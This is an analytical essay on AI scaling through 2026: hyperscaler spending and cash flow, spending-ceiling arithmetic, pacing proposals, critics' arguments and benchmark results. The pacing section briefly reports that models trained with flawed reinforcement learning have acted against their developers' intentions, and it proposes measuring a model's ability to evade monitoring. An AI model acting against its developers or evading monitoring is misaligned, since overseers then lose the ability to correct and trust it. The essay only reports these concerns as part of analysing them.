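Most of the money comes from a few very large companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts planned capital spending for 2026 by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $720–740 billion. In 2025 they spent about $410 billion (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Fitzgerald's figures imply about $250 billion for 2024, so spending grew about 1.6-fold in 2025 and is on course to grow about 1.8-fold in 2026. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI.

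| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |

Microsoft lowered its planned spending by $5 billion in October because other firms were late delivering capacity, which suggests it would have spent more if it could.

These budgets are large enough for the 2030 forecast. The supercomputer in Epoch AI's 2025 projection would cost $200 billion, less than Amazon plans to spend in 2026. It is less clear whether budgets can keep multiplying, because the companies are already running short of cash.

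Free cash flow is the cash a business generates from its operations minus its capital spending. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet's was negative for the first time since it went public in 2004, according to the Chinese financial news report *AI支出暴增拖累科技巨头自由现金流 2026年或转负* (中财网, 2026). In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, all had negative free cash flow, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Microsoft's was still positive. Analysts expect the combined free cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta to fall from $180 billion in 2025 to −$64 billion in 2026 and −$186 billion in 2028.

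With Oracle, the four companies had also committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). This total includes energy, some unrelated items, and leases of up to 30 years, so it isn't a budget for the next few years. But it will be hard to cut if demand is lower than expected.

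Demand has grown quickly so far. *Analysis-AI investment boom puts Big Tech’s free cash flow under pressure* (Murugaboopathy and Dogra, 2026) reports that the investments were starting to show returns. Alphabet's cloud revenue was up 82% on the year before, and customers had committed to spend about $2.3 trillion with the four companies. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion a year by July.

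That is only about a seventh of what the four companies plan to invest in 2026. The comparison is a little unfair, because data centers last for years and also serve other customers. But AI companies are large buyers of computing power, and their ability to meet their commitments depends on future revenue and funding. Investors are already nervous. On 30 October, Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of concerns about AI spending and partly because of a poor forecast from Intel.

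Analysts expect the companies' spending to keep rising. 中财网 reports forecasts of about $860 billion for 2026 and nearly $1.2 trillion for 2027, which are higher than the companies' own plans. Even so, spending would grow only 1.4-fold. If chips keep improving 1.49-fold a year, the computing power this money buys would roughly double each year, noticeably slower than the recent 2.5-fold growth, even if no company cut its budget.

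### What happens when spending hits a ceiling

A simple example shows how much depends on money. Assume the following:

- The largest training run at the end of 2026 takes $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and costs $1 billion. The cost is a round number for illustration.
- Compute per run grows fourfold a year.
- Chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, so the cost of a run must grow by $4/1.49 \approx 2.7$ times a year.
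- At some ceiling the cost stops growing. Nothing else runs short.

The number of years until the cost reaches a ceiling of $S$ billion dollars is then $\ln S / \ln 2.68$:

| Ceiling for one run | Years until the cost reaches it | Compute at that point |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 2.3 | $1.3 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP |
| $100 billion | 4.7 | $3.2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP |
| $1 trillion | 7.0 | $8.1 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP |

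Raising the spending ceiling tenfold would extend growth by only 2.3 years. With a ceiling of $100 billion, growth would last until the summer of 2031 and go somewhat beyond Epoch AI's forecast. A ceiling of $1 trillion would mean spending more on one training run than all four companies together plan to invest in 2026.

At the ceiling, compute grows 1.49-fold a year instead of fourfold. A hundredfold increase would then take 11.5 years rather than 3.3, so a chart of loss against date would flatten sharply even though the scaling law still held.

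Better methods would partly offset the slowdown. If they make each unit of compute twice as effective every year, which is near the middle of the estimates for past progress, the time needed for a hundredfold increase in effective compute would rise from 2.2 years before the ceiling to 4.2 years after it. But progress in methods also depends on compute, so it might slow as well.

Spending is unlikely to stop growing all at once. If spending on a training run rose 1.4-fold a year, as capital spending is forecast to do in 2027, compute would grow about 2.1-fold a year, and a hundredfold increase would take a little over six years.

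### Slowing down on purpose

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons growth might slow. Since late 2026, AI companies have also been discussing whether to slow down voluntarily.

When Pachocki published OpenAI's losses, he proposed using them to set limits. Developers would agree not to train a model below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase preferred a limit on loss to a limit on compute because it also covers gains from better methods.

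*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists several problems with the proposal that Pachocki acknowledged. Losses are hard to compare between companies, don't correspond to particular dangers and don't reflect progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go. Larsen and colleagues add that companies could game the measure. They consider the proposal good but weaker than others.

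凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) summarises three objections Kaplan made in his reply for Anthropic. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. A company could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. And if a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents of this kind. Lorica notes that Anthropic also worries developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

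Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. This correction seems sensible, because test scores rose a lot while OpenAI's loss was flat. Under a limit on loss alone, developers could again choose to let pretraining plateau while their models' abilities kept improving.

Anthropic has meanwhile slowed down a little on its own. According to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), it has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

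Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining may achieve very little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). Other developers have not stopped, and Anthropic can start the delayed run with better methods because its smaller-scale research continues in the meantime.

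A waiting period before each new model is used in research should have a larger effect, because it recurs. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

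In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) instead propose limiting the compute that companies use to make AI more capable, including compute for experiments. They estimate that capping this use at 15% of each company's compute from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by about a year. All of these numbers depend on uncertain models of how much AI will speed up research, but they suggest that postponing a single large training run delays progress much less than restricting the research that makes the next run better.

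## Are there abilities that size alone cannot deliver?

Some researchers doubt that a larger language model will ever do certain things well, even if developers can keep adding chips, power and data. Their doubt is about whether more parameters, text and pretraining compute will be enough, so someone can share it and still expect rapid AI progress from new ways of training.

Results on the ARC-AGI tests suggest that language models can gain abilities from changes other than size. François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the first test in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few small coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Facts memorised from the web hardly help. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet writes that scores took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o.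 Seven months after GPT-4o came out, a preview version of o3, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning, scored 76%, or 88% with 172 times as much inference compute. OpenAI had also trained it on some of the public example puzzles, so part of the gain may have come from practice.

In early 2024, critics had good evidence that larger models alone wouldn't solve these puzzles, but those who concluded that AI wouldn't solve them soon were wrong within the year. Gains from reinforcement learning are evidence that size alone is not enough, but also that progress won't stop. Size still matters, because reinforcement learning works better on a stronger base model.

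### Can a text predictor learn how the world works?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks predicting text is the wrong foundation. He left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which is staking $1.03 billion on an alternative, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

LeCun restated the argument in Seoul in October 2026, as Jo (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*. He said language models capture the knowledge in text, images and video but often get physical cause and effect wrong. They can prove theorems, while robots struggle with housework that a 10-year-old can do without training. He also said, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), that nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere, though a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice.

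LeCun wants to build world models, which predict how the world will change after an action. In an April lecture that Brown University (2026) summarises, he explained that a system with such a model can use it for planning. If $f$ is the world model, $\hat s_t$ the predicted state of the world at step $t$ and $a_t$ the action taken then, planning means searching for the actions that lead to the best predicted outcome:

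$$\hat s_{t+1} = f(\hat s_t, a_t), \qquad \min_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\ \text{cost}(\hat s_{T+1})$$

A robot clearing a table could then reject a movement that would break a glass without having to break one first.

Learning $f$ from video is difficult because most of what a camera records is unpredictable, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. A language model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but no network can do that for every possible video frame. AMI Labs uses a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which turns each observation into a shorter list of numbers and predicts the next list instead of the next image. This lets it leave out details that nobody could predict. Training has to prevent the network from giving every observation the same list, because the lists would then be perfectly predictable but contain no information about the observations.

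LeCun's record is poor on questions that people can put into words. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. As Leopold Aschenbrenner pointed out in *Situational Awareness* (2024), GPT-4 could easily reason about such things a little over a year later. Evidently, what people write contains a good deal of physical common sense.

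In Seoul he said that current AI replays knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software, according to the Korean news site iNews24. A more likely reason for the exception than the one 凤凰网 gives, that code and mathematics involve predictable sequences, is that programs can check many answers in both fields, so reinforcement learning can take a model beyond the text it learned from. Predictability seems an incomplete explanation because the solution to an open problem, such as the one OpenAI's model found for the Navier–Stokes equations, is hardly predictable from earlier texts. If automatic checking is the reason, the exception should spread to other fields as people find ways to score the work automatically.

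Robots are better evidence for LeCun. Sutskever partly answered the driving example in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview by Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks his own vision was already good enough for driving when he was five, and that much of this ability may have come from evolution. The teenager's few hours of practice would then come at the end of a very long training process. But this doesn't help a model that learns from text, because most of the ability to see and move that we inherited isn't written down.

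LeCun's alternative hasn't solved the problem either. According to Tech Times, May 2026 preprints from his circle prove that the JEPA training target is sound but also show that current models are still brittle.

### Right most of the time

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks are unreliable on problems unlike those they trained on. *“Math is hard” — if you are an LLM* (Marcus, 2023) uses multiplication as one example. Researchers had trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 50 million arithmetic records and reported that it could calculate without a calculator. Marcus replied that 70% accuracy is terrible for multiplication. The product of 47,323 and 19,223 is always 909,690,029, and a system that understood the procedure would get it right every time. He concluded that no amount of training data gives these models a true understanding of multiplication.

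There are 8.1 billion ways to multiply one five-digit number by another, so 50 million records could cover at most 0.6% of them. A model that got a good share of these products right must have learned something more general than a list. It might have learned the right procedure but carry it out imperfectly. Long multiplication takes roughly 50 small steps here, and a model that gets each step right 99.3% of the time gets the whole answer right about 70% of the time. At 99.99% per step, it would succeed 99.5% of the time. A score of 70% could therefore come from a model that lacks the procedure or from one that has learned it but makes occasional slips, and the second kind of model can improve a great deal.

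That is roughly what happened in mathematics. Models learned to write out their steps, and reinforcement learning made the steps more reliable. Three years after Marcus's post, models were solving research problems.

Marcus's latest statement is more cautious about what models can't do. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), published on 13 November, he writes mainly about money but adds that the systems are still unreliable and poor at following instructions. He grants that "there is an argument that things are improving" but doubts that they will improve fast enough to justify the investment. He could be right about that even if no ability is permanently out of reach.

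### Puzzles and games that models had not seen

Later ARC-AGI tests measure generalization more fairly than multiplication does, because each task has its own rule. They also bear on LeCun's argument. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, find out what each action does, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. This requires something like a world model, although the worlds are far simpler than a kitchen.

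Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that o3 had scored only 3% on the second version. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, people could solve all of its games and frontier models scored under 1%. Mowshowitz gives the results of newer models in two posts from November 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, which quotes ARC Prize, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*:

| Test | Earlier score | Score in November 2026 |
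|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | under 1% (frontier models, March 2026) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted for OpenAI's models | – | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

The same model scored almost 30 points higher with software that suited it better, so a low score can come from the setup as much as from the network. Marcus or LeCun could fairly answer that people adapted the software, and that a human player needs no special version of the game. The standard setup is the better comparison with people. The best models still fell short on it, but their scores had risen from almost nothing to more than two thirds in eight months.

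These scores are strong evidence that such models can handle some unfamiliar tasks, but weaker evidence of how much more capable the models became. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, warns that scoring zero on a benchmark seldom means complete inability and scoring 100% seldom means mastery, so equal gains in score don't measure equal amounts of progress. Scores also have to level off as they approach 100%, even if the models keep improving, so a plateau there is not by itself evidence that the models have reached a limit.

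### From scaling back to research

Sutskever told an audience in 2024 that pretraining as people knew it would end. A year later, he explained to Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research, when people tried many ideas, and 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling, when companies had a recipe that reliably produced better results with more compute and data. He said companies liked the recipe because it was a low-risk way to spend money. But data is finite, and compute is now so large that he doubted another hundredfold increase would transform everything, though it would certainly make a difference. He expected a return to research, "just with big computers".

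He didn't think progress would stop. He described the move from pretraining to reinforcement learning as a change from one kind of scaling to another, then questioned whether to call it scaling at all. A company that finds a better way to train is using its computers more productively, and the important question is whether it could find an even better one.

Sutskever's main complaint is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solving every available problem and memorising every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models are a more extreme version of the first. He suspects that developers make this worse by designing reinforcement learning tasks with the published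 tests in mind. That could explain why a model can score well on hard tests but introduce a second bug when a user asks it to fix the first, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

This explanation should make us a little suspicious of any rapid rise in test scores, including the rise on ARC-AGI. But it doesn't explain new results in mathematics, where nobody had a solution that developers could train the models on.

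His forecast only partly fits what happened in the year after the interview. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell quickly in 2026, so there was more to gain from the old recipe than the talk of a new age suggested. But Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of Anthropic's progress, which looks more like research with big computers than a race to build the largest network.

Patel asked how a small company could tell which of its 50 ideas was the next transformer without the compute of its rivals. Sutskever answered that important ideas have needed surprisingly little compute. AlexNet, the image classifier that made neural networks popular in 2012, used two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. He added that his rivals have to divide their compute among customers, products and many lines of research. His answer is reasonable, but the transformer's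 advantage over older networks was much smaller in small training runs, so a small test could miss the next transformer.

His company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion at the time of the interview and $7 billion by August 2026, when Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be close. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported that the company had also gained access to Nvidia's newest hardware. Investors have evidently found the argument persuasive, but the interview didn't describe the new training method in enough detail for anyone else to test it.

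Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research lab before co-founding the startup Adaption Labs, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the relation between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. She concludes that a company that relies on scaling alone will miss better ways to improve its models. Part of her evidence is that small models keep outperforming much larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed the older Falcon, which has 180 billion.

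Parameter counts exaggerate this contrast. Falcon's developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta used more than 15 trillion, so by the $6ND$ rule Falcon took about 5 times as much compute, despite having 22 times as many parameters. Doing better with a fifth of the compute is still good evidence for better methods and data, but it doesn't show that size has stopped helping, because the two developers trained their models differently. Meta also trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the same data as the small one, and the larger model did better. Hooker's evidence is a good reason to look for better methods and data, and once a developer has them, a larger model will usually still improve on a smaller one.

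### Learning after training ends

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. It can use its context, the text it is processing, but each new conversation starts from the same parameters. People keep learning throughout a job, and some critics think no model with fixed parameters can replace them, however large it is.

Sutskever agrees that this matters. He told Patel that the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and the success of pretraining had both encouraged people to imagine a finished system that can already do every job. By that standard humans aren't AGIs, because they lack most of the necessary knowledge and learn it as they go. He imagines a superintelligence as something like an extremely able 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel added that many copies of such a system could learn different jobs at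 once and then combine what they had learned, which people can't do.

Developers can't simply leave the training running, because training a network on new examples tends to damage what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The usual substitutes are a long context and written notes. Patel guesses that a new employee at Sutskever's company becomes productive within about six months. In that time, or about 1,000 working hours, someone who reads or hears 9,000 words an hour takes in 9 million words, or about 13 million tokens. A model with a million-token context could hold two weeks of that. The rest would have to go into notes, which capture facts well but are a poor way to pass on a skill.

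Scaling does improve one kind of learning that doesn't change a model's parameters. Brown and colleagues found that larger versions of GPT-3 gained more from examples in their context. Models also got much better in 2026 at ARC-AGI-3, which requires a player to learn a game's rules while playing. Companies can also retrain, using lessons from how people used the previous model, and OpenAI released a better base model about every two months that year.

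It isn't clear how much the limitation still hurts models' performance. Most benchmarks give the model a fresh start on every task, so they would barely show a handicap that appears only after weeks in the same job. A good test would have people and models work for the same organisation for several months, then compare how much each had improved since the first week.

### How the forecasts turned out

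Critics of scaling expected too little progress. In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone else had also underestimated it. The general public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records on other questions, were furthest off. AI experts underestimated progress by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Even Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed that by July.

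This counts against predictions that progress would stop. It is only weak evidence on whether size alone would have been enough, because the forecasts covered models that developers had improved in every way they could. Forecasters also prefer questions with clear numerical answers, which tend to involve the kinds of task that reinforcement learning improves most. Their record might be different on questions about judgement or housework.

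### How much a child learns from

The amount of data that models need remains one of the critics' best arguments. Children usually hear or read fewer than 100 million words by age 13, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023). DeepSeek-V4 was trained on 33 trillion tokens, or roughly 24 trillion words, which is more than 200,000 times as many.

The comparison leaves out everything a child sees. LeCun has often argued that vision supplies far more data than language. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, that is

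$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \times 10^{6} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

DeepSeek's training text is about $1.3 \times 10^{14}$ bytes, at 4 bytes per token. But much of what the eyes record is repetitive, and children born blind also learn to talk, so vision can't be the whole explanation.

Evolution may explain some of the rest. Sutskever accepts this explanation for vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years, but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. People still learn these subjects quickly and reliably, so he infers that the brain uses a better general method of learning. He allows that this method could be harder to copy if neurons do more computation than researchers think.

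Under Chinchilla's formula, a larger network can't make up for training on only as many words as a child encounters. Kim and colleagues trained on 200 million tokens, a little more than a child's 100 million words. Even their best recipe would get no lower than a loss of 3.17, compared with about 1.97 for Chinchilla. These losses are equivalent to choosing among 24 and 7 equally likely tokens, respectively, though the comparison is rough because the texts differ.

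That recipe still did much better than an ordinary one, though, and it relied partly on large networks. Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, goes much further, speculating that networks far larger than their data seem to require could learn to generalize as people do if developers trained them with very high learning rates and strong regularization, which discourages memorising. In some small experiments, a network first memorises its examples and then, after much more training, suddenly finds the general rule, a change called grokking. Gwern hopes his proposed training would produce grokking on a large scale. If he is right, size is part of the answer to Sutskever's complaint, but only if developers also change how they train the networks. Nobody has shown that this approach works for a large language model.

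Poor data efficiency also matters less for a model than it would for a person. Every child has to learn arithmetic separately, while a company trains a model once and can then run millions of copies. The weakness matters most where little data exists, such as in a new branch of science or the internal practices of one office.

### Judging research proposals

Newer models have so far not become better at judging research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which was better in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, Wang (2026) repeated the test with three newer models. Two scored close to the 50% expected by chance, and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it in the same month that it scored 100%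 on ARC-AGI-3.

This doesn't mean that models are getting worse at judging research. With 92 pairs, random guessing will score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even the best early result was barely distinguishable from guessing. But if the new models had come close to human performance, the test would probably have shown it.

TASTE is probably hard for the same reason as METR's open-ended tasks, since no program can score a research proposal on the spot. Improvement on mathematics has apparently not carried over. The experts' labels are also only opinions, and people matched them only about three quarters of the time. A better version would use about 1,000 pairs, which would narrow the range of scores expected from guessing to 47–53%. It would also use older proposals whose results are now known, and test only models trained before those results came out.
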